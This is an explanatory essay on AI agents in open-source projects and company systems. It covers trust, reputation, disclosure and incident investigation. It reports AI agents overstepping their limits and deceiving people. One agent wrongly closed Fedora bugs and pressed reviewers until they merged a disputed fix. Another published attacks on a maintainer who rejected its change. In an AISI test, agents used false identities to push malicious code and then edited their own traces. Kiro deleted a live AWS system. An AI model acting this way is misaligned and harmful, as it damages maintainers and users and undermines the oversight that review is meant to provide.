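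The account had assigned dozens of bugs to itself, although Giovannini did not maintain the affected software and so could not fix it in Fedora. It had closed some bugs as soon as a fix was proposed or merged in the original project, before the fix had reached Fedora's users. It had dismissed others as not bugs, sometimes with a comment that mostly repeated the original report. In one case it confidently blamed a computer's firmware and recommended installing a driver, a step Williamson thought difficult and potentially harmful.

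Williamson worried most about incorrect fixes that a related account had submitted on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their software. In Anaconda, Fedora's installer, the account answered objections with generated text that, in his words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". The account described the pull request as a fix for a bug that made installation fail, but *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reports that it preserved a startup option that seemed unrelated to the bug. AI Beat (2026) lists four other projects that received patches, including an image viewer and a tool that controls administrative privileges.

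According to The Context's *An AI Agent Ran Amok in Fedora* (2026), Anaconda 45.5 came out on 26 May, the day before Williamson's message, and the reversal followed in version 45.6 on 2 June. The Context implies that 45.5 included the disputed fix, but Borisov's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* reports a more limited statement from Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team. Kolman said that the team had reverted the disputed fix and that two related changes were already in 45.5.

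Williamson went through the account's history and found that the suspicious activity had begun on 7 April, with unexplained changes to one bug's severity and priority. The first reassignment came on 12 May. AI Beat credits another Fedora contributor, Yanko Kaneti, with noticing the strange bug changes and raising them in a chat room after about seven weeks. The agent's activity on the bug list exposed it when code review had not, because anyone who knew Fedora's customs could see that the account was breaking them. A more capable agent, or one whose operator had included those customs in its instructions, might have followed them and left Kaneti much less to notice.

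### Three explanations

Later on 27 May, Williamson told the lists that Giovannini had replied privately, saying that someone had compromised his credentials and that he was not behind the agent. A public message from Giovannini's address repeated this and said he had regained control. The sender named a new "official" GitHub account and promised to mark anything he had personally verified with the invented word "NATCIOS". Williamson pointed out that the GitHub account was an hour old. The recent emails also did not read like Giovannini's earlier ones, and Williamson suspected an AI had helped write them.

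Williamson could think of three explanations: Giovannini might be telling the truth, he might have been running the agent all along, or an attacker might still control his email and be writing in his name. Williamson did not feel qualified to choose between them, and he apologised for raising the possibility that Giovannini was responsible. He also stressed that nothing he had found looked outright malicious, although he had not yet reviewed everything the accounts had done. The motive was still unknown when *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* appeared two weeks later.

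If someone stole the account, Fedora needs better login security. The project had discussed requiring two-factor authentication for contributors after the xz attack, but It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the only result was a recommendation for its most trusted packagers. When the argument resumed in June, one contributor recalled that some of those packagers had threatened to leave if two-factor authentication became compulsory, and another pointed out that Bugzilla used a separate login that might not support it.

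If Giovannini was running the agent, a second login check would have made no difference. Fedora's policy already held people accountable for AI-assisted contributions and required them to disclose the AI's involvement. It's FOSS concludes that the policy could not apply because the account was stolen, but that assumes Giovannini's explanation is true. If an attacker was still writing in his name, the project needed a way to confirm his identity without relying on his accounts, such as a call from someone who knew his voice.

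Williamson had the public bug history and a handful of emails, whereas the investigators of Flight 1282 could obtain records from Boeing and interview its staff. GitHub might have had more revealing evidence, such as where the logins came from. After the suspect GitHub account was disabled, its comments appeared under "ghost", the label that GitHub gives every deleted account, which made it difficult to trace everything the agent had done there.

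### Cheap work, borrowed standing and endless replies

Whoever was behind Jia Tan had to pay for years of skilled work, which AI agents can now imitate for much less money. Gao and colleagues describe a widening gap between the effort of producing a contribution and the effort of checking it, because AI reduces the first but does not automatically reduce the second. In the earlier example, suppose an agent cuts the cost of earning commit access from $30,000 to $300. The thief who expects to make $10,000 now has a reason to try, and could try at 100 projects for what one used to cost. Honest contributors save money too, so useful work still gets done, but that work is now only weak evidence that a contributor is honest.

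Kolman wrote that the Anaconda team had spent a lot of time reviewing changes from what looked at first like a keen newcomer. The replies began to seem a little strange, but they remained plausible and responded to the team's questions. He did not claim that this was an attack, but he warned that the early stages of one could look much the same, as they had at xz, where a contributor first earned trust by making harmless changes.

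His description complicates a common explanation of what went wrong. The Context emphasises that the patch came from a legitimate account that had been active since 2016. That describes the Bugzilla account, whose group memberships allowed it to reassign and close other people's bugs until Kevin Fenzi, another Fedora contributor, revoked them. But the Anaconda pull request came from a separate GitHub account whose owner looked new to the team. The agent's use of an established account explains the trouble on the bug list better than it explains the merge, which seems to have had more to do with persistence.

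Stolen accounts are still a serious problem for reputation, because someone who steals a password can use a reputation that another person spent ten years building. Giovannini was not an especially active contributor, so his account was less useful to an attacker than one with commit access. If projects react to AI agents by distrusting new accounts, old ones will become more valuable, and more people will try to steal or buy them.

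Persistence also used to be informative, because people with weak patches often gave up after a few rounds of objections, and those who kept answering patiently usually understood the change. An agent can write its twentieth reply about as easily as its first, but the maintainer needs another evening to read it. Romanchuk and Bondar worried that reviewers would face too many changes to understand, but at Anaconda, repeated replies about a single change were enough to wear a reviewer down.

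### Pressure on maintainers who refuse

The strangers who pressed Collin to accept help were presumably people. In 2026, AI agents put similar pressure on maintainers, apparently without anyone telling them to.

People download Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers require a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. In February 2026 one of them, Scott Shambaugh, closed a pull request from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a post attacking him by name. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh's own account, describes how the agent searched his contributions and personal information for material, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. He thought that probably no human had told the agent to do this, but he could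 not be sure because he did not know who owned it. The operator came forward later.

Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post, but he had more to lose than the agent did. He uses his real name, and a future employer might ask an AI system about him and receive the accusations as fact. The agent's name was new and easy to replace. Concern for reputation normally restrains whoever is asking for trust, but here it made the maintainer who refused that trust vulnerable. Other maintainers might now accept a doubtful change to avoid the same treatment, and nobody would know how often that happened.

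A more alarming case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 hacking test in which staff gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The worst of these involved an agent that used false identities to press a maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

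The campaign resembled the one at xz, but all the behaviour AISI found took place within four days. The conditions were unusual, since ordinary users do not get models with those filters turned off. Some faulty instructions also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task legitimately. AISI could not determine when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. Human review worked this time, though AISI thought it had only narrowly succeeded in several cases.

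### Accepting fewer changes from strangers

Projects can protect themselves by accepting fewer outside changes. SQLite, a database found in most phones, has long published its code while accepting very few contributions. Dawid Ciężarkiewicz, a maintainer quoted by LWN in April 2026, said he was moving in the same direction because he has to assume that a stranger might be hiding something malicious, and because reviewing their code and agreeing on style takes time. A good patch used to save him enough programming to be worth the trouble, but he thinks it almost never is now that AI can write the change for him.

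This makes sense when the maintainer already knows what needs changing. He still has to check the AI's code, but at least he chose the task. An outsider who knows something he does not, such as how the software fails on unusual hardware, can report the problem without sending any code.

The drawback is that projects also find new maintainers through pull requests. Collin was easy to pressure partly because he had nobody to share the work with. If projects stop working with strangers, more projects may each depend on one exhausted person.

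Free accounts weaken milder limits. A rule allowing each newcomer two open pull requests does little against someone with 50 accounts. A limit on the total from all newcomers protects the maintainers' time, but agents could fill the queue and crowd out people. The Context quotes a programmer who forbids any use of AI in contributions to his project. He admits that his rule works mainly because he receives few enough contributions to talk at length with each contributor. As agents get better at conversation, he may need to hold those talks by video or in person.

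### Disclosure and evidence

Disclosure rules make a project's expectations clear to honest contributors. They also let a maintainer close an undisclosed AI contribution without debating its merits, which would have spared the Anaconda team some of the replies. But they work only if the contributor admits using AI or someone detects it. Gao and colleagues note that people may disclose only part of what they did, or describe it as suits them. Even when maintainers recognize a contributor's name, they can now infer less from it about how a particular change was made.

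They therefore propose attaching evidence to the change itself. A project would publish a file that sorts its code by risk and lists what contributors must provide for each level, such as test results, known limitations and a person's confirmation that they checked the work. None of the 50 GitHub projects they audited had such a system covering the whole project. In a trial, 15 reviewers correctly identified a change's risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the new materials and in 15 of 37 without them.

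That is a large improvement in identifying which changes need careful review, but false claims in the evidence are harder to identify. Under the design, agents would also help prepare that evidence. Anaconda's reviewers already had a detailed but wrong explanation of the fix. The proposal would help most where a reviewer can check the evidence independently, for example by rerunning the tests.

### Registers and reputation scores

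In April 2026, before anyone had noticed the agent, Fedora asked its members about a proposal to make standing more formal through a new status called "Fedora Verified". According to LWN's summary, the status would decide who may vote in the project's elections and run for its committees. It would not have changed who could close a bug or merge code into Anaconda. Fedora could extend it to those rights, but the criteria would be hard to choose, because an agent could quickly meet a requirement for a certain amount of activity, and an old stolen account would meet one for length of membership.

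Debian is traditionally stricter. Applicants for full developer rights normally need an existing developer to vouch for them and other developers to sign their cryptographic key after checking their identity. These checks don't prove that an applicant is honest, but they make a second identity much harder to establish, and the developer who vouches also risks their own reputation. The process is harder for people who live far from other developers or have good reasons to remain anonymous.

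Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a register for the agents themselves. A third party would give each agent an identifier linked to a legally responsible person. Like a licence plate, it would not publicly identify the owner, but people could ask the registry to trace them if the agent caused harm. Each agent's profile could list its underlying model, the tests it had undergone and what its owner had authorised it to do. Unlike Bovell's compulsory licence for agents that spend money, this register could start as a voluntary scheme.

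Such a register might have helped Shambaugh find the owner of MJ Rathbun. It would have helped Fedora less, because an agent using a person's account can pass as that person and show no identifier. Maintainers cannot treat a missing identifier as suspicious unless they can tell agents from people. They could ask every contributor to prove they are human, but Hadfield and colleagues want to keep that burden small. Their identifiers are also "pairwise", which normally means that an agent shows a different one to each party it deals with. This protects the owner's privacy, but two projects could not tell that the same agent had caused trouble at both unless whoever runs the register told them.

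*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes another scheme, which would score agents on past work. It would keep a separate record for each type of task and give more weight to thoroughly checked results. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate in automated tests, while a newer agent has completed 30 security audits with an 85 per cent success rate, as judged by expert reviewers. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent for a security audit, but the proposed scheme would favour the second. Agents would also have to put up collateral, which they could lose for poor work.

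This is a better measure than counting merged pull requests, but it is only a design, and Chishti and colleagues say they do not yet know how best to treat newcomers with no record. It also would not solve the problem of a patient attacker. Until 2024, Tan would probably have scored well on the kind of work xz needed. Even a long clean record has statistical limits as evidence, and it is a poor guide to what someone will do if they are waiting for a better opportunity. Collateral might help if it were worth more than the attack, but a deposit large enough to deter whoever was behind xz would exclude almost every volunteer.

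### Whose reputation is at stake

When a human volunteer does bad work, their own reputation usually suffers. With an AI agent, the bad record could belong to several parties, some of which can escape it more easily than others.

| Whose record | What it helps to predict | Cost of a new identity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | Little, because its owner can change the model or instructions | Almost nothing |
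| The model version | How copies behave under similar instructions | Nothing for an operator who can switch models |
| The operator | How carefully someone supervises and limits the agent | Low if anonymous, high if publicly known |
| The developer | How well a company trains and tests its models | High for an established company |

Open-source projects now mostly judge the account, which is the weakest of the four bases. Williamson linked the activity at Fedora to two GitHub accounts and one account at the KDE desktop project. Economists call this the problem of cheap pseudonyms. If anyone can easily take a new name, the worst penalty for misconduct is starting again as a newcomer. A project can make that penalty matter only by treating all newcomers, including honest ones, with suspicion.

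Records for a model version are useful because they combine many users' experience. In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the 122 runs and accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. A maintainer could reasonably take that into account, but most of those actions came from one continuous episode, so they are weaker evidence than 17 separate incidents would be. To use such a record, a maintainer also has to know which model is behind an account, which nobody established in the Fedora case. Even then, a model's general record would not show whether its operator had told it to deceive people.

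An established AI developer has a valuable name and cannot easily change it. But its reputation reflects what a great many customers do with its models, and most of that use is unrelated to any one project. The developer may also be unable to stop a particular agent. Shambaugh pointed out that agents like the one that attacked him run on free software on people's own computers, sometimes with models that no company controls.

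That makes the operator the best party to hold responsible, if the project knows who the operator is. For an installer or a login program, maintainers could reserve commit access for people whom other contributors have met, and let them use agents under their own names. Contributors would then have a reason to supervise their agents, because a mistake would damage a reputation that took years to build and could not be replaced by opening a new account. Strangers could still report bugs and suggest changes. This policy would not stop every attacker, since a government could send someone to conferences to meet the other contributors.

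## Software projects maintained by AI agents

Some established maintainers now run agents on their own projects and answer for the results. Users of these projects know whom to hold responsible, unlike at Fedora, where nobody could establish who was behind the agent. But they are less able to tell how closely that person is paying attention, because users usually judge whether a project is well maintained by signs such as recent changes and prompt replies, and agents can produce both.

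### Two people and their agents at Bootstrap

Bootstrap is a free set of ready-made layouts, buttons and menus for building websites. Two people, Julien Déramond and co-creator Mark Otto, handle its day-to-day work. Déramond (2026) reports in *Triaging open source with agents* that the project received 186 issues (bug reports and requests) and 838 pull requests in a year. About 130 outside contributors sent 216 of the pull requests. By mid-October, 60 of these had been merged, 106 had been closed without being merged, and 50 were still open.

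Déramond maintains about ten projects in his spare time, and agents have done most of the work on them since 3 October 2026. *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents* (Déramond, 2026) describes how one session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, plans the work and assigns each task to a background agent. Déramond calls this session the conductor, and it never writes code itself. The background agents are in four tiers, which run on progressively more capable models. They record their progress in a shared database, so a new conductor session can carry on if the current one ends.

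Every agent must follow about 460 lines of written rules. They specify where it may work, what it may write on GitHub, how it must describe a change and how it should ask a question. Other rules protect Déramond's time. An agent waiting for his answer must not hold up other work, and each project has a cap on how many things can wait for him. Agents must ask him one question at a time, with enough explanation that he can answer without opening anything else.

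The arrangement grew out of an earlier job in which Claude opened about 80 pull requests in eight days. Déramond found that the slow part was reviewing the code, which he did between other reviews or on his phone in the subway. He now tries to avoid the overload that Romanchuk and Bondar warned of by limiting how much reaches him. But when he answers a question without opening anything else, he relies on the agent to describe the problem correctly, and a mistaken agent could leave out a detail that would have changed his answer.

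The agents have less freedom on Bootstrap itself. They read every open issue and pull request, try to reproduce the problem, and draft a reply. If code is needed, they prepare up to three alternative fixes. They also score each item by how easily a maintainer can deal with it. A score of 9 or 10 means the maintainer can paste the drafted comment and close the item, or merge the change, while 0 to 2 means someone has to make a decision about design or scope. The agents post nothing, so Déramond or Otto has to post replies, close items and merge changes by hand.

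In one session the agents found nine open items that someone had already fixed. They also flagged a small, correct fix from a first-time contributor that had gone unreviewed since July, and Déramond merged it. In another case they recommended closing a pull request from 2022 and drafted an explanation, but Otto wrote his own explanation when he closed it.

Bootstrap's open items fell from more than 500 to 230 within a few months. The triage tool can't have caused most of that drop, because Déramond introduced it only in October. But the team had already been using AI in other ways while developing a new version.

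### One request's path through Vercel's AI SDK

Vercel, a web hosting company, maintains the AI SDK, a library that programmers download more than 20 million times a week to add AI features to their software. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the chain of agents Vercel built in response, each with one narrow task.

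On 24 July a user asked for a way to exclude chosen websites from an AI model's web searches. The first agent labelled this a feature request and posted its reasons. An agent then wrote a small test program to confirm that the feature was missing, the counterpart of reproducing a reported bug, and drafted a specification. Another agent wrote the code, ran a live search with Wikipedia blocked, and opened a pull request with the result attached. A review agent rated the risks as low or nil and approved the change.

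Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, then read the agents' evidence and the code, and merged the change. The agents adapted it for two older versions of the library. It conflicted with the code in one of them, and an agent submitted a repair seventeen minutes later. Grammel reviewed and merged both.

The agents work in isolated environments that hold only the passwords and keys a task needs, because anyone, including an attacker, can post an issue. A person reviews each change according to its risk, glancing at a documentation fix but thoroughly reviewing a new feature that other programs will build on.

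After just over four weeks, open issues had fallen by about 17 per cent, from a peak of 1,022 to 844, and open bugs by roughly a quarter. Agents wrote between 25 and 35 per cent of the changes merged each week, and closed over three-quarters of the issues closed in July. Vercel also updates older versions more often, a job its staff used to skip because resolving the conflicts took too long.

These are good results for a month, but Grammel and Dodds don't say how many of the agents' changes later caused trouble. Vercel also sells the hosting that the agents run on, and the article ends by inviting readers to deploy a similar system. The agents' pull requests are public, so an outsider could at least count the later repairs.

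Grammel prefers these agents to outside contributions because, after a long run of successful fixes, "we develop trust in that particular agent configuration" (quoted in MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). He means a specific agent, with a specific prompt, working on one category of bug. That record is narrower and more useful than an account's reputation, but it is available mainly to Vercel, which decides when the prompt or the model changes. Users have to trust Vercel to notice when the old record no longer applies.

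### What agents have improved

In 2011 Ben Balter, then a student, wrote WP Document Revisions, a plugin that adds document storage to WordPress websites. By 2023 he had nearly stopped working on it, and it went 14 months without a release. The UK Ministry of Justice relied on the plugin, but he found out only when one of its developers asked for a new version. In *AI made open source fun again* (2026), Balter counts seven commits (recorded changes) of his own in 2023 and four in 2024. Between January and early November 2026 the project had 756 commits, of which his agents made 478. He says he carefully read every change the agents made, an average of between one and two a day, which one person can manage.

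Balter also reports mistakes. He failed four times before he learned how to work with an agent, and he says that moving fast made the plugin safer, "mostly". WP Document Revisions' *Changelog* suggests some exceptions. Version 5.1.1 fixed a flaw that let someone editing one document obtain another document's file, but the fix added a check that discarded legitimate files, which version 5.1.2 corrected. Earlier entries list two crashes and a flaw that let people bypass a security key. The entries do not show who wrote the faulty code, and some of it may predate the agents. Still, a neglected plugin might have kept such flaws for years, so a burst of security fixes can indicate better care.

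Contributions from outsiders using AI have improved too. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for adding command-line windows to apps, and estimates that about 80 per cent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, recalls that he found AI-written fixes in other people's copies of his code before anyone sent him any. They tended to patch symptoms, and one batch, apparently produced by an agent, was not worth merging. Over the past year, AI fixes have mostly been "in the right ballpark". Many agents still take the shortest route to passing a test, so he has AI reviewers look for wider problems before he reads a patch line by line. He also learns from each pull request about a problem a real user had. Simon Willison, who maintains a tool for working with language models, likewise treats AI-assisted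 patches as bug reports with examples attached, and sometimes writes his own fix.

Agents' failures can also reveal where code lacks tests or comments. At Astro, a framework for building websites, an agent kept changing the same line of code to fix a series of related bugs, and each time broke something else. Phillips explains in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count* that no test covered the line and no comment gave its purpose. Once the team added a comment, the agent left the line alone. The comment will also help the next person who works on that code.

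### What users can still see

Few users read a project's code, so most judge its health by outward signs. The table lists the usual signs and whether agents could keep each one looking healthy if no person still understood the code. The last column is an inference from what the agents described above can do, not a measurement of how users respond.

| Sign | What users tend to conclude | Could agents keep it healthy? |
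|---|---|---|
| Frequent commits | Someone is working on the project | Yes, they can work to a timetable |
| Quick replies | Someone reads the reports | Yes, often within minutes |
| Few unanswered issues | The maintainers are keeping up | Yes, though they may close some wrongly |
| Several maintainers | The project would survive losing one | Partly, since one person's agents can do the work of several |
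| Patient, friendly tone | The maintainers are coping | Yes, at any hour and after any provocation |
| No public signs of exhaustion | Nobody is about to quit | Yes, if they write the messages in which it would have shown |

Commit activity has probably lost the most value as a sign that a person is looking after a project. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that starts an agent session five times a day to work on eight of Holloran's projects. New pull requests would keep appearing if he went on holiday. Balter attributes every commit from his account since May 2025 to AI. Someone who looked only at the contributor list would think he had returned to programming. They would be right that he is looking after the plugin, but only because he reads what the agents write.

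Reply times have changed as much, and a fast reply no longer necessarily means that a person found time for the project that day. In *When it's the maintainer who's AI-pilled* (2026), a user describes reporting two bugs to a project whose maintainer works with AI. He apologised for his vague reports and planned to investigate further when he had time. The maintainer's side fixed one bug in an hour and a half and the other in three hours, with a thorough test to stop it from recurring. This was excellent service, and the speed is no reason to think the fixes were careless.

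Some signs that a person is still maintaining a project are harder for agents to keep up. On Bootstrap, the AI SDK and Holloran's projects, a person still has to merge each change. If that person disappeared, merges would stop and finished pull requests would pile up publicly. Requiring a person to merge changes therefore helps reveal a maintainer's absence as well as providing a check on quality. A project that lets agents merge their own work loses both benefits. However, the merge record doesn't show whether the maintainer read the changes before approving them.

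Users may learn a little more from refusals. Phillips warns that language models tend to force a fix even when the reported bug does not exist, and Astro uses a separate agent to check whether the behaviour was intended. A maintainer who turns down a plausible change and explains how it would harm another part of the program shows some understanding. Users can also track how often a release repairs the one before it. This measures the work itself, but the evidence comes late, and busy projects will have more such repairs because they release more.

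### A tired maintainer, before and after

In an invented example, one unpaid woman maintains a file-upload tool that 2,000 websites use. The tool has 140 open issues. *How Claude Code is helping me as an open source maintainer* (2025) shows a similar number, 139, for a real project, openvpn-install. The woman last published a release 14 months ago. Her replies take three weeks and are usually short, such as "Sorry, no time this month." One user has asked whether the project is dead, and nobody has answered.

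A company that depends on the tool can see that it has a problem. It could pay her, lend her a programmer or start moving to another tool. Another user might start fixing bugs and stay. Neil James became the second maintainer of WP Document Revisions this way. He reported a bug in 2017 and later did most of the work in every year but one from 2019 to 2024.

The maintainer then sets up agents that answer reports, write fixes and prepare releases, and she approves each change from her phone. Three months later, the tool has 15 open issues. The agents reply within an hour, thank people for their detailed reports and never sound irritated. A new release comes out every two weeks. When a user asked whether the project was dead, an agent correctly replied that it was under active development.

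Users could be seeing quick replies and regular releases for two quite different reasons. The agents may have taken over the chores the maintainer hated, leaving her time to read every change, in which case the tool is better maintained than it has been for years. Or they may produce twelve changes a day that each need fifteen minutes' attention. Reviewing them all would take three hours and she has half an hour, so she glances at the test results and approves them. After a year she no longer knows how the tool decides who may open a file. Either way, the company cancels its plan to lend her a programmer, and the user who might have become a second maintainer leaves because his bug was fixed quickly.

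This is speculation about how people would react, but it has some support. The user whose two bugs were fixed within hours realised that his own pull requests were now hardly needed. But agents that hide a maintainer's exhaustion may also protect the maintainer. The strangers who pressed Lasse Collin to share control of xz could see from his public messages that he was struggling. If an agent had answered for him, they would have had less to exploit, though people willing to help him would also have been less able to see that he was struggling.

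With little effort, a human maintainer could restore some of the trust users have lost by writing a short note every few months about how many hours she spent on the tool, which parts she still understands and whether she wants help. She could also answer questions about the project's future herself, because an agent's polite reply to "Is anyone still looking after this?" is of little use to the person asking.

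### What maintainers say they have lost

In 2026 the Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with an average of about a quarter across all projects. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main worry, while those of smaller ones named code quality. About a quarter of projects had no check on AI-assisted code.

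These figures are estimates by a fairly small group, and the first combines two things that can occur separately. De Icaza estimates that a far higher share of his pull requests are AI-assisted, and he is grateful for them. Respondents who used AI said it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut reviewing time by more than 40 per cent, though about one in five said it slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Three in four maintainers used AI to help vet contributions, but more than half said AI had not improved trust within their community.

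A discussion at EuroPython 2026 may help explain that last answer. Fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects talked for over two hours with pyOpenSci, a group that supports scientific software. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human contact, although the organisers had expected to hear about the time that reviewing takes. Many of them had found it rewarding to help someone turn their bug report into a first contribution, and this was part of what kept them motivated, but they have no one to teach when an agent submits changes in batches.

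Maintainers also often could not tell whether a contributor was a person or an agent. One maintainer suspected that a contributor was an agent and said so, then learned that the person had written the text the night before. Wasser adds that contributors who turn to an AI tool first may also see less of the people answering questions and shaping the project. She worries that they will start to treat maintainers as infrastructure.

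Fifteen people at one conference are too few to show how common these experiences are, and Astro's team had a different one. They feared that automated replies would feel impersonal, but Phillips says they now talk to users more, in chat rooms and in discussions of new features. The two accounts may be compatible, because Astro's maintainers chose to hand over routine conversations, whereas the people at EuroPython were mostly describing agents that contributors had chosen to use. Maintainers who stop answering routine reports can spend that time with people only if people still come to the project.

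### How often people disclose AI's part

In the Linux Foundation survey, about one in five contributors said they never mention using AI. The true share could be higher, since people who hide their AI use may also be less likely to admit it in a survey. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model. Brian Proffitt of Red Hat, interviewed in RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), described forms on which contributors state whether AI wrote a change and, if so, what the prompts were. He conceded that the forms depend partly on an honour system.

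Researchers, like maintainers, have difficulty identifying AI-written code when nobody discloses it. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 9,427 pull requests from four coding agents, using data up to August 2025. They identified the pull requests by searching for traces that the agents leave, such as the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The search could miss a pull request if a developer had deleted that line, so the study cannot show how much AI-written code goes undisclosed.

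Projects accepted 6,819 changes disclosed as the work of AI agents, on average about 74 per cent without modification, and only 1,501 had any review comments. Someone may still have read a change carefully and left no comment because they had nothing to add. Cynthia and colleagues also found that less experienced members of a project were more likely to merge an agent's work without running automated checks.

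Disclosing AI use can also put honest contributors at a disadvantage. De Icaza offered the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in its own product. He disclosed that AI had helped, and Godot rejected the fix under its rules. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements and can keep them in its own copy. He understands why a project of that size wants to protect its volunteers, but he points out that the rule would not have blocked the same fix if he had not mentioned AI.

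Maintainers disclose their own use of agents in different ways. Vercel's agents post under their own name, so anyone can list what they wrote. At Bootstrap, an agent's draft may appear under Déramond's or Otto's name after one of them has approved it and perhaps rewritten it. This makes it clearer than at Vercel that a person takes responsibility for the reply, but less clear who wrote it. Déramond has described the system publicly, but someone reading a single reply would not know which parts he wrote.

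Jason Brooks, also of Red Hat, argued in the same interview that every agent has a human behind it who started it with some intention. That helps establish who is responsible, but the person paying for an agent may never have read the code it writes. Users would learn more if maintainers recorded whether a person read each change before it was merged. These records would again depend on maintainers' honesty, though implausible claims, such as 200 careful readings in one day, would be easy to spot.

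## Amazon's Kiro outage and the investigation of AI agents

Open-source maintainers who use agents usually leave the agents' changes in public view, but companies that use agents on their own systems rarely publish anything comparable. In mid-December 2025, an AI agent was changing part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, when a tool that customers use to track their spending stopped working. The public learned of it two months later from the Financial Times, which cited anonymous employees. Amazon disputes their account of the cause and holds nearly all the records that could show who is right.

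### Deleting and rebuilding a live system

The agent was Kiro, a programming tool that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. Four people familiar with the outage told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running system and its settings. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Programmers often rebuild a test system this way because starting over is easier than finding the fault. Rebuilding is a poor choice for a system that customers are using, unless a replacement is already running.

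A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters but played it down. Amazon said the outage had affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The company blamed "user error". The engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

### Why nobody else had to approve the change

AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, which gives both the colleague and the engineer explaining the plan a chance to spot mistakes. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions, so the rule did not stop Kiro. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes the rule as applying to Kiro's own proposals, while The Decoder describes it as applying to the engineers. In both accounts, this engineer's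 permissions were enough for the change to go ahead without a second approval.

Amazon said that, as another safeguard, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless a user changes that setting. The company's statements do not make clear whether the engineer had changed it or had approved the deletion without realising what it would do.

The two accounts are compatible. The deletion required both broad permissions and Kiro's decision to delete the system rather than repair it another way. Amazon and the newspaper's sources mostly disagree about which of these to call the cause.

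Like Amazon, accident investigators would probably look beyond the last action before the failure, but they would also look beyond the engineer. The NTSB traced the missing bolts at Boeing to inadequate training, guidance and oversight. At AWS, it would ask who had set up the role and why the tool inherited all its user's permissions. It might also ask about pressure to use the tool, since Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and were tracking it closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

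Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. The same permissions would have allowed it in either case, but an agent may still be more likely than an engineer to delete a working system. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could test this by comparing how often agents and people with the same permissions make damaging changes on similar tasks, but its public statements on the outage include no such figures.

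After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Companies add safeguards after human mistakes too, and a second reviewer could catch errors by a person or an agent. The changes can therefore be consistent with the claim of user error, though The Decoder thinks they cast doubt on it. The Stack more usefully pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a second agent running on the same model could approve the first one's work, both might well have the same fault.

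The newspaper also reported a second disruption, involving another Amazon tool. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let an agent work without intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first replied that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and outsiders cannot check either statement.

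### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

A similar argument began within weeks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing account details and prices for six hours. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for a meeting of engineers that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, as quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The newspaper reported that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

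Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied introducing new approval rules and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

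Some of the disagreement may be about scope. Amazon's denial covers incidents in a single week, whereas the original note reportedly described a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year. "AI-written code" is also narrower than "AI-assisted changes", which could include a change an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's advice. Amazon said the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user's error spread further than they should have. But by its own account, an outdated wiki page and an AI tool that relied on it also contributed.

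The deletion from the note may have innocently corrected a mistake in the draft, but it may also have spared the company embarrassment. The journalists had both versions but, unlike an investigator with legal powers, could not make anyone explain the change.

### Logs and reruns

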